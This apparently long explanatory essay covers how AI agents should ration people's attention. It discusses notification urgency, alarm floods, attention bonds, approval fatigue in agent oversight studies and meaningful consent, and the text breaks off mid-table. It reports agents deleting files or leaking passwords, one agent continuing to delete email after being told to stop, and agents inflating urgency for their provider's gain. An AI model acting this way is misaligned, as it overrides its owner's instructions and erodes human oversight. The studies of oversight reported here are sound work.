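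App developers choose the level. Apple tells them to use the time-sensitive level only for something that is happening now or will happen within an hour, and never for marketing. The flight offer does not meet that test until 14:00. Users see an explanation of the level the first time an app uses it, can turn it off, and later get occasional prompts asking whether they still want it. Developers need Apple's approval to send any critical alerts, according to Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical*.

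Companies that run online services use paging systems to wake an engineer when something breaks. Typically the system pages the engineer on duty, then the next person on a list if the first doesn't acknowledge the page within a set number of minutes. This works because the company has agreed the list with its staff, pays for the duty and can expect somebody to answer. Few people have a similar arrangement with a relative for personal matters such as flight changes.

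Industrial plants have the most detailed rules. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide, while ISA lists the 2016 edition of its standard. Summaries of the 2016 standard and earlier editions of the guide give targets for each operator:

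- about one alarm every ten minutes on average
- no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes
- about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) explains the average alarm rate by the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover, which is roughly ten minutes. *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* (Foord) gives EEMUA 191's limits for each priority: fewer than five high-priority alarms a shift, two medium-priority alarms an hour and ten low-priority alarms an hour.

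Real plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) includes figures from Matrikon, an industrial software company. The last row below is the number of daily alarms multiplied by the high-priority share.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
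| High-priority share | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| High-priority alarms per day | 7 | 420 | 525 | 700 |

The 35% figure is the same for every industry, which suggests a rough estimate, and the figures are at least fifteen years old. But even if they are far off, operators would still get far more top-priority alarms than anyone intended. The consequences can be serious. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

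Even the recommended rate of one alarm every ten minutes would be intolerable for an office worker. It adds up to 60 in a ten-hour day, twice the thirty proposals in the invented example, and unlike a control-room operator, an office worker is not employed to answer alarms. The industrial approach is more useful for its strict definition of an alarm. EEMUA 191 requires a defined response for every alarm, and ISA publishes separate guidance for notices that are not alarms. An agent could follow the same rule by marking a message urgent only if it can name an action the person must take and a deadline for it, which would exclude progress reports.

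### Making the signal fit the message

These schemes assume that people benefit when more useful messages come with more noticeable signals. Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere tested this assumption in *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption* (2007). They first timed how quickly 12 people noticed ten visual signals while working on a computer, then chose three of the signals. People took about nine seconds to notice a yellow exclamation mark on an icon in the corner of the screen, about three to notice an icon that slowly grew and shrank, and about one to notice a dot that followed the mouse pointer.

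In the main experiment, 24 other people played a memory game with 64 cards and received a hint roughly every 65 seconds. The best hints revealed five matching pairs. Middling hints pointed to two cards that matched only 40% of the time, and useless hints were remarks such as "Nice weather we're having." In one round, better hints came with more noticeable signals. In another, every hint came with the slowly growing icon. A third round had no hints.

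People found the matched signals less annoying and thought the hints helped them more, though the statistical evidence for both differences was only moderate. Gluck and colleagues excluded four participants who missed too many hints. Of the remaining 20, 15 preferred the matched round to the other two. Game scores and reported effort did not differ significantly between rounds.

People's opinions of the signals depended on what the signals conveyed. In the first experiment, where signals carried no message, 82% of people ranked the dot that followed the pointer as the most annoying. In the second, 35% said without being asked that they liked or loved it, because it brought the best hints. Nobody had told them how the signals related to the hints, and only 40% worked out the whole scheme. Some others understood it but kept checking the faint signal because they did not trust it. An agent should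 therefore tell people what its signals mean, and people need some experience of accurate signals before they can safely ignore the quiet ones.

The experiment tested usefulness, not urgency, since every hint was about the game in progress. It also tested matching under the most favorable conditions, because the researchers knew exactly how useful each hint was. An agent has to estimate usefulness, so it will sometimes use its loudest signal for something unimportant, such as a newsletter.

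### Why most urgent flags can be wrong

An agent's needless messages outnumber its useful ones on a quiet day, and its urgent flags have the same weakness because urgent matters are rare. Suppose the assistant correctly flags 90% of urgent proposals and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In the invented example, 2 of the 30 proposals are urgent, so on average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 urgent proposals and 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 others. The share of flags that are right is

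1.8 / (1.8 + 2.8) = 39%

Now suppose the person connects more accounts, and the assistant finds 300 possible proposals a day, still with only two urgent ones. It flags the same 1.8 urgent proposals but also 0.1 × 298 = 29.8 others, so the share falls to

1.8 / (1.8 + 29.8) = 6%

The person now gets about 32 urgent alerts a day, 30 of them false. For half its alerts to be right, the assistant would have to cut the share of non-urgent items it flags as urgent from 10% to 0.6%.

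Checking flagged proposals a second time raises the share of flags that are right from 6% to 35%, if the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. But the assistant then catches only 81% of urgent proposals. Asking the same model twice probably helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Looking up the booking on the airline's own site is a better second check than rereading the email.

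People learn to distrust a flag that is usually wrong, and some organisations build that distrust into their procedures. Foord describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, where the operator's instructions for a fire alarm began with checking that it was not false, which contributed to a significant delay in telling the train driver. The inquiry recommended removing that step, which is sensible for a fire, but spending a minute checking a flag about a flight change does little harm.

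### How "urgent" loses its meaning

Wrong flags can also be deliberate, because senders often gain when people notice their messages, and an urgent label is an easy way to get noticed. *Attention Manipulation* (2017), an economic theory paper, starts from the point that people with limited attention may buy whatever they happen to notice, which gives firms a reason to compete for attention as well as to argue for their products.

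A provider whose agent exaggerates urgency gets all of the gain but bears only part of the harm. Suppose ten companies each provide an agent to the same person. Marking a routine proposal urgent makes the person more likely to read it, which is worth 5 cents to its provider. It also makes the person a little slower to respond to every later urgent message, which costs each of the ten providers 0.8 cents. The exaggerating provider gains 4.2 cents overall, while the other nine lose 7.2 cents between them. If all ten reason this way, every proposal gets marked urgent, and the providers and the person all end up worse off.

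Urgency labels can inflate even when nobody has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Foord mentions a gas platform in the Mediterranean with 6,000 alarms, half of them at top priority, whose operators said they couldn't tell from the priorities what to deal with first. Hills examined two companies' alarms for a university dissertation and found high priority assigned at five to six times the standard rate. Perhaps engineers who rate one alarm at a time worry more about being blamed for rating it too low than about how a high rating affects the other alarms. By contrast, Foord notes that nuclear submarines have only about 30 "alarms", for faults that could kill people or sink the boat, and that thousands of other faults are called "warnings".

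An honest agent can also pass on someone else's exaggeration. It usually learns of a deadline from an email, and shops write "last chance" in emails about sales that run every month. Fraudsters also invent deadlines to make people act before they think. The agent should give a deadline in a stranger's message little weight until it has checked it.

### Ten agents, one person

A person may soon have one agent for work, another from their bank and several more from shops and airlines. *Calm Agent* (2026) notes that dealing with agents draws on the same attention as the person's main work, and lists handling simultaneous requests from several tasks as an open problem. Existing systems offer few examples to follow. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a review of software that helps people analyse data visually, found only two agents that reported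 their own availability to other agents, and no system that let the human user do the same.

Capping each agent separately does not solve the problem. If ten agents each make three of the invented day's thirty proposals, a cap of five messages per agent blocks none of them, and the person gets all thirty. A cap of one message per agent cuts the total to ten, but an agent that found both the cancelled flight and the contract can report only one of them, while another agent uses its message on a newsletter.

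Good timing by each agent can make interruptions worse by bunching them together. If ten agents all wait for a meeting to end, the person then gets ten messages at once. Escalation can overload the second contact in the same way. A partner who agreed to fill that role for one agent may hear from four in an afternoon.

### A reserve, an audit and a broker

If a cap runs out too early, the system can reserve part of the budget for urgent messages. This stops newsletters from using up the space for a notice about a cancelled flight, but messages wrongly flagged as urgent can still fill it. If agents flag five proposals in a day and only two are urgent, a first-come reserve of two messages gives each urgent proposal only a 40% chance of getting through. The reserve should therefore be large enough to allow for the expected false flags, and urgent messages should be able to take ordinary places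 when it runs out.

A reserve also gives agents a reason to exaggerate urgency unless somebody checks the labels afterwards. Defining urgency as the loss from waiting makes such checks possible. A reviewer, or a program with access to the records, can check whether the offer closed at 15:00 and whether the person would have lost anything by reading about it in the next digest. Clicks are a poor substitute for these checks, because an exaggerated label attracts clicks.

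Industrial plants usually start by checking what share of alarms has each priority. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* suggests taking action when more than 15% are high priority. This test catches an agent that labels far too many proposals urgent, but an agent can pass it with nearly all its urgent labels wrong, so an audit also has to check individual labels. The assistant that found 300 proposals flagged only about 11% of them as urgent, and 94% of those flags were false.

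It should also look for urgent proposals that the agent failed to flag, but a random sample will seldom find them. In the same example, the assistant misses one urgent proposal every five days, among more than 1,300 unflagged ones. Searching for proposals that expired without an answer would be much quicker.

A plant can reduce its alarms considerably by fixing the worst ones first. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of the activity, one of them going off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%. With several agents, the equivalent is to find the one or two that exaggerate urgency most and temporarily stop them from sending urgent alerts.

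The most complete remedy is a broker, a single program that receives every agent's proposals and selects which ones reach the person. Wang and colleagues recommend coordinating questions centrally in systems with several agents and accounting for the attention each question uses. With one cap of five messages for all ten agents, a broker could send the flight, the contract and the three best remaining proposals. It could also merge duplicates, spread out messages after a meeting, and check whether another agent has already contacted the partner.

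A phone's notification system is already a weak broker. It controls delivery for every app, but it relies on the urgency level each developer declares and doesn't compare messages across apps. A stronger broker would need to see the evidence behind each proposal, so one program would have access to bank messages, work email and medical appointments. If it failed, no agent could reach the person. Its provider may also sell agents and have reason to favour them, so the person should be able to inspect what the broker held back. Still, a broker is the only one of these measures that can enforce a limit on the person's total load.

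### Paying for the right to interrupt

Economists have proposed charging senders for the attention they use. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) designed an "attention bond" for junk email. The recipient sets a price, and a stranger must deposit that amount to send a message. After reading it, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. Known senders go on a list and pay nothing.

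The bond relies on what senders know about their own messages. Suppose the bond is 50 cents and each message is worth 20 cents to its sender. A careful sender whose bond is kept by recipients 10% of the time expects to lose 5 cents per message, so they send it. A careless sender who loses the bond 90% of the time expects to lose 45 cents, so they don't. A flat tax on every message would charge both senders the same amount, so it would stop both or neither.

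Loder and colleagues show that bonds can do better than a perfect filter, which blocks exactly the messages the recipient would rather not read. If reading a message wastes 5 cents of the recipient's time but the sender gains 30 cents, the filter blocks it. If the sender instead posts a 10-cent bond that the recipient keeps, both are better off.

Recipients may set the price too high, however. If the values of messages are spread evenly over a range and the recipient always keeps the bond, then

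best price for the recipient = ½ × (largest gain to a sender + average loss to the recipient)

best price for both together = average loss to the recipient

where each gain and loss allows for the costs of sending and reading. If the largest gain is 60 cents and the average loss 20 cents, the recipient does best by charging 40 cents, although 20 would be better overall. Of the messages that people would send for free, two-thirds still arrive at 20 cents and only one-third at 40. Recipients also have some reasons to return bonds, such as a reputation for fairness that attracts worthwhile senders. But some may pretend to be interested in a subject just to collect the money.

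The evidence that prices change behaviour is encouraging but limited. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with email postage in which senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients did not see postage as a sign that a message was valuable. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, objects that attention bonds could be unworkable because criminals send mail from hijacked computers. A post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice predicts that the scheme would be expensive to build and a "non-stop source of fraud and scams". Both problems could recur with AI agents, since someone who hijacked an agent might spend its owner's money on bonds.

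Bonds suit agents that represent strangers, such as a shop's agent trying to reach a new customer. They suit a person's own assistant less well, because the person has already invited it and may pay for its bonds through the subscription. Bonds also favour senders who can afford to lose money, so a television shop may outbid a clinic. For invited agents, a broker could use points instead. Each agent might start the week with 100 points and stake 20 on every urgent alert, getting them back if an audit confirms that the alert was urgent. An agent that exaggerated too often would run out of points and be unable to send urgent alerts, but it could still send ordinary messages.

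### Who sets the limits

Users know best how much an interruption disturbs them, and they bear most of the stress, so they should have the last word on caps, quiet hours and second contacts for personal matters. Apple's rules mostly follow this principle, since users can silence every app, although government alerts still get through in some places.

An employer can reasonably expect to reach staff about a few matters during working hours, and about emergencies when they are on duty. But it has an incentive to set the limits too high, because it gains from fast replies while its staff bear the strain. Control rooms with too many alarms sometimes need more people. IChemE Safety Centre notes that a persistently high alarm rate may call for a change in resources, and Foord points out that the Channel Tunnel had too few operators for its first fire because managers had planned staffing for normal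 running. An employer whose agents keep exceeding a worker's attention budget should likewise reduce the agents' messages or share the work among more people before raising the budget.

The provider can best enforce technical limits, such as requiring approval for the loudest alerts, but it may profit when people use its product more. It can reasonably set a maximum for every agent and let users choose anything lower. The default matters most because few people change their notification settings. Some users will miss useful proposals if it is too low, but they can ask for more, whereas many will mute the agent altogether if it is too high.

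## How repeated approval requests affect human judgement

An approval request uses a person's attention as a safeguard. It can prevent harm only if the person notices that something is wrong with the action. Leaving aside good actions that people refuse by mistake, its average value is

value of asking = chance the action is bad × chance the person notices × harm avoided − cost of asking

Suppose 1 in 100 of an assistant's actions would waste 200 minutes of a person's time, and reading a request properly takes half a minute. If the person notices 80% of bad actions, each request saves an average of 0.01 × 0.80 × 200 − 0.5, or 1.1 minutes. If they notice only 20%, each request wastes an average of 0.1 minutes. The break-even point is 25%. People who click without reading spend less time on each request, so even careless approvals may save slightly more time than they take. The greater danger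 is that a designer trusts the agent with riskier actions because somebody is supposed to be checking them.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to scrutinize approval requests less as they accumulate. It resembles notification fatigue, except that a tired person may approve a request instead of ignoring it.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

People had to respond to repeated security warnings long before they had to approve the actions of AI agents. In records of more than 25 million browser warnings from 2013, users of Chrome and Firefox continued to the website after fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software or phishing. But Chrome users continued after 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which helps a browser check that the site is genuine. They dismissed the most common certificate error faster and more often than rarer ones. Habituation may be one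 reason, but badly configured sites also cause many false alarms, so ignoring these warnings was often reasonable.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported brain scans showing that habituation begins quickly: activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported scans taken over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

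The people in the scanner saw 260 warnings a day, far more than anyone normally would, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

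Students in one experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, yet the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both groups had the same rules, so habituation to the warning's appearance probably explains much of the decline. The rest may have come from experience, since installing a risky app did no visible harm and rejecting one meant having to find another.

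Routine messages can make people less careful about a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman and click "continue" on a progress notice after each one. A single security warning replaced the notice after either the first picture or the fifteenth. The results imply that about 25% of people accepted a permission request that closely resembled the notice after one picture, and 46% after fifteen. There was no clear increase for two warnings that looked very different from the notice. People responded to a picture of a yellow duck equally quickly at both points, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. An agent that uses the same box and buttons to request approval for archiving a newsletter and paying an invoice may therefore make its owner quicker to approve the payment.

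Some pop-up designs resist habituation. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) found that more repetition cut the share of people who responded to a change in a pop-up's text to about a third. Repetition had no such effect with two designs that made people interact with the changed text. An agent could similarly ask its owner to select the amount of a payment before approving it. That takes longer, so it suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

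### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment on approving an AI agent's actions appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code is an agent for programmers that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

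Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated reviewer, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were a poor backup for the reviewer. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

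Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Some testers may have brought habits from other software, and others may not have understood the commands.

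Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline. Anthropic does not report assigning session length at random, and people who click quickly may get through more requests. To measure fatigue properly, researchers would need to randomize whether the dangerous command came fifth or fiftieth, and count testers who stopped before reaching it.

The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. Programmers with their own work at risk would probably refuse more often. And Anthropic was testing its own product while announcing that automated review would become the default. Its comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer or the testers stopped a safe one, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits weaken the comparison between people and software more than they weaken the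 finding that most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### When bad requests are common

People did much better in two other experiments in 2026. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The group refused 59.6% of these seven, taking about eight seconds per request. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which few people would mind and most of the group allowed. They refused 68% of the other six.

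In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them for actions that broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw ordinary short requests refused 45% of the unsafe actions.

| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
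| Hossain and colleagues, short request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has good reason to keep checking. The students in the alarm experiment by Bliss and colleagues mostly responded about as often as the alarm was right. A person who treated approval requests the same way would hardly ever check them if only one in 100 was bad. The three experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Yan described every action in plain language and asked people to judge whether it was appropriate, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. Bad requests are probably harder to catch when they are rare, but these results can't show how much harder.

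The wording of a request matters too, because even an attentive person cannot judge details that the request leaves out. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look right, but the file contains individual invoice entries that the user wanted to keep private.

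Volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, and 57% when the requests included the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised the share to 67.5%. When the same facts were organised around the action's consequences, volunteers refused 76%, though the difference between these last two versions may be due to chance. Each group had only 20 people.

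People took longer to judge the fuller requests, with a median time of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the organised version, compared with 16 for the short one. At those speeds, 50 requests would take about 14 minutes in the short version and 28 in the organised one. People also refused 14% of the safe actions with the organised version, compared with 8% with the short one. An agent that explains its requests properly therefore has to send fewer of them.

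### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem. However, the approval rate alone cannot establish that users aren't reading. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer and someone who refuses 3% at random both approve 97% of requests, but the random reviewer lets through 97% of the bad ones.

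Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. For most of these users, the rule covered either every command or programs such as Python that can run any code they are given.

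Some of these choices are sensible, such as when a programmer switches off the checks inside an isolated copy of a project, where the agent can't damage anything important. But a rule allowing the agent to run Python covers every script it writes later, including one that deletes files, and the person who made the rule may have been thinking only of the script they were approving.

### Damaged files and hurried programmers

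*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Most described actual damage, such as deleted documents or leaked passwords, and the rest described weaknesses that could cause it. In 105 reports, failures of user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what would happen. A few reports involved both problems.

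Someone could read some approval requests carefully and still not know whether to approve them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In another case, an agent asked its user to approve a long line of code that replaced one word in a file, but also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards.

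Public reports cannot show how often people approve bad requests, because people rarely write about the ones they refused. The reports also do not show that the 80 users who had turned off approval requests would have prevented the damage if the agent had asked. Anthropic's results suggest that many would have approved the action.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three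 hours.

In the survey, 77% said they still looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Focusing on such requests is a reasonable way to save effort if the risk is visible in the request, but it would not help with a script whose name reveals nothing about its contents.

The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so it probably overstates how careful they are. It is better evidence of why people stop reading than of how often they do. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. An assistant that learned from hurried clicks could start asking less often, even if its owner did not want that. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers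 train models on the responses of people who have stopped checking.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can show users a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

One explanation is that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, when the person is still thinking about what they want, and a mistake in it can affect everything that follows. A request to run a command may arrive while the person is doing something else. If so, designers could improve oversight by replacing many small requests with a few larger ones.

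Plans may also deserve rejection more often. A plan contains several steps, any of which could be wrong, and a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they prefer another approach. Suppose people object to 3% of steps, whether a step appears in a plan or in a request of its own, and reject a plan if they object to any step. If the objections are independent, they will reject a plan with 16 steps

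1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of the time. The whole gap could therefore arise without anyone reading plans more carefully, and replacing commands with plans might not catch any more dangerous actions.

Both explanations may be partly right. If plans often need changes, people learn that reading them is worthwhile and may then notice more of the serious mistakes. Rejection rates can't separate the two effects, because they depend on how many faults there are and how many of them people notice.

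An experiment could separate them by planting the same fault in plans and in single requests. Programmers would work on their own projects, and at some point the agent would propose deleting a folder of customer records. The software would block the deletion even if they approved it. Researchers would randomize whether the deletion appeared as a step in a plan or as a single request, and how many requests came before it. They would make the same share of plans and single requests faulty, so that people had no more reason to expect a fault in one than in the other.

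If people examine plans more closely, they should catch the deletion more often in plans than in commands. If they catch it equally often in both, closer scrutiny does not explain the gap. Independent experts could then judge a sample of ordinary plans and commands to see whether plans contain more faults. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14% and 30%. The researchers would also need to count how many sound plans and commands people rejected, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

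Varying the length of the plan would test whether larger decisions help. People might notice the deletion in a three-step plan but miss it among 15 harmless steps. Even reading a plan carefully protects people only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent may depart from its plan when a step fails, so it should still ask separately before doing anything its user cannot undo.

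## When an approval counts as meaningful consent

When a person presses "approve", the software records a permission, but the person may not have consented. Consent affects what the agent and the company behind it may fairly do. For example, taking $640 from a café owner's account to pay a permit fee is helpful if the owner agreed to it, but otherwise it is close to theft.

### Four conditions

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else's action "under a certain description", and the consent is valid if the person is capable of deciding, knows enough and agrees voluntarily. People may also change their minds, so a doctor may not carry out a substantial treatment that a patient now refuses, even if the patient agreed to it several times before.

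For an agent's approval request, this suggests four conditions:

- information: the person understands what the agent will do and what will follow from it
- voluntariness: the person can refuse without pressure or trickery
- specificity: the person agrees to this action, and not merely to something like it
- revocability: the person can withdraw the permission, and the agent then stops.

Ordinary approval requests often don't give people enough information to understand what they are approving. When Hossain and colleagues tested how well people understood the actions they were judging, those who saw short requests answered correctly only 57% of the time.

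Consent can be involuntary when refusing means losing too much. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, updated its guidelines on consent. The National Law Review reports that the guidelines rule out "cookie walls", which keep people off a website unless they accept tracking, because such consent is not freely given. An agent that did no work until its owner gave it access to every account would apply similar pressure.

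Withdrawing a permission can be difficult. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting her email anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) note in *Options, Not Clicks* that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no mechanism for revoking a permission. The protocol leaves that to each application. A user can't withdraw consent to an email that has already been sent, so the other conditions for meaningful consent matter most for actions the agent can't undo.

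How strictly to apply these conditions depends on the stakes. The encyclopedia limits its requirement to substantial interventions. A glance is surely enough for archiving a newsletter, but not for signing a contract.

### The argument from limited attention

If consent requires understanding, a busy person can consent only so often. The argument runs as follows:

1. An approval is consent only if the person understands what they are approving.
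2. Understanding a request takes attention.
3. A person has a limited amount of attention each day.
4. Therefore, beyond some number of requests, further approvals are not consent.

Privacy policies are a precedent. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated how long Americans would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. They estimated 1,462 sites per person and ten minutes per policy, which comes to 244 hours a year, with a plausible range of 181 to 304. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, but their inputs produce 244.) Reading for 244 hours a year means 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year.

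McDonald and Cranor valued the time Americans would need to read privacy policies at $781 billion a year, when online advertising brought in about $21 billion. The exact sum is debatable because most of it comes from valuing an hour of reading at work at twice the average wage. But a system that relies on people reading for 40 minutes a day plainly doesn't get informed consent from most of them.

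The same calculation works for approval requests. Suppose a person will spend 15 minutes a day on them and takes 33 seconds to judge each one, the median in Hossain and colleagues' study for requests that explain their consequences. The person can consider 27 requests properly. If the agent sends 60, the person has 15 seconds for each.

### How much must a person understand?

Many participants in medical research misunderstand basic facts about it, including its risks and the fact that the treatment is experimental. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, point out that these people never validly consented on the standard view, which requires them to understand whatever the researcher has a duty to disclose. Bromwich and Millum (2013) defend a weaker requirement, under which consent can be valid even if the person misses some of what the other side ought to have told them. *Understanding,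 Communication, and Consent* holds, however, that a person must at least understand what they are authorising.

The weaker requirement fits everyday approvals better. An agent that wants to book a hotel should disclose the price, the dates and the cancellation terms. Someone who approves without noticing the check-in time has still consented to the booking, but someone who thinks they are approving a hotel search has not.

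Another objection is that people who ignore a clear explanation have only themselves to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many areas of life, what seems to matter is whether someone had the opportunity to choose well, not how well they chose. But it adds that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again. An agent's developer is often in the same position. If someone approves a ten-page contract less than a second after it appears, the developer can tell from its records that they cannot have read it.

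The objection also assumes that the person had a real opportunity to understand each request. Someone with 15 minutes does not have the opportunity to consider 60 requests, even if each one is clear, so the argument from limited attention holds even if consent requires only a fair chance to understand.

### Agreeing without reading

Understanding takes attention, but the attention need not go to the request itself. A person may approve a request unread because the agent has handled fifty similar matters well, or because they could lose at most five dollars.

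In *Informed consent and routinisation*, Ploug and Holm surveyed 1,372 internet users, recruited mainly through Facebook, about the terms of online services. They found that 60% did not read the terms for at least two of six common kinds of service, such as banking and shopping. Some of the reasons people gave suggest that they had stopped thinking about the matter. Among people who skipped the terms when installing software, 72% said they had to read such things too often or that all terms were the same. For social networks, 24% gave only reasons that involved some judgement, such as good experience with the provider or having little to lose.

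Ploug and Holm call consent "routinised" when it has become an unreflective habit, and argue that such consent no longer protects people's freedom to act on their own reasons. They distinguish a habit that covers identical decisions from one that spreads to different decisions. Someone who approves the same weekly backup without reading the request runs little risk, but the habit becomes dangerous when they also approve a payment without reading the request.

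An unread approval can therefore be consent if the person trusts the agent because of experience with similar requests and knows roughly what they could lose. An agent's good record with newsletters, for example, is not a reason to trust it with contracts.

### No fixed number of requests

Attention is limited, but that doesn't mean approvals stop being consent after a particular number. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had people install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners and carried out their choices where it could. For a week, half saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and half at most once an hour. The difference had no significant effect on what they chose.

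In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, perhaps out of habits formed long before the experiment. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree.

The European guidelines describe "click fatigue", in which people who receive many consent requests stop reading them, according to Global Compliance News (2020). An owner who has learned this habit from other software may therefore give an agent's first request of the day no attention, but give the fortieth plenty because it concerns a house. A cap on one agent's requests can reduce this fatigue but can't remove what other software causes.

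The argument from limited attention thus supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. As people receive more requests, fewer of their approvals rest on any judgement about the action, and the click alone doesn't show which ones do.

### Five ways to get agreement

Besides asking about each action, a designer can let people set standing rules, have software review actions, group decisions into a digest, or treat silence as agreement. None of these automatically meets all four conditions.

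| Arrangement | Information | Voluntariness | Specificity | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Good if the request shows consequences and the person reads it | Good if refusing is easy | Strong | Until the agent acts |
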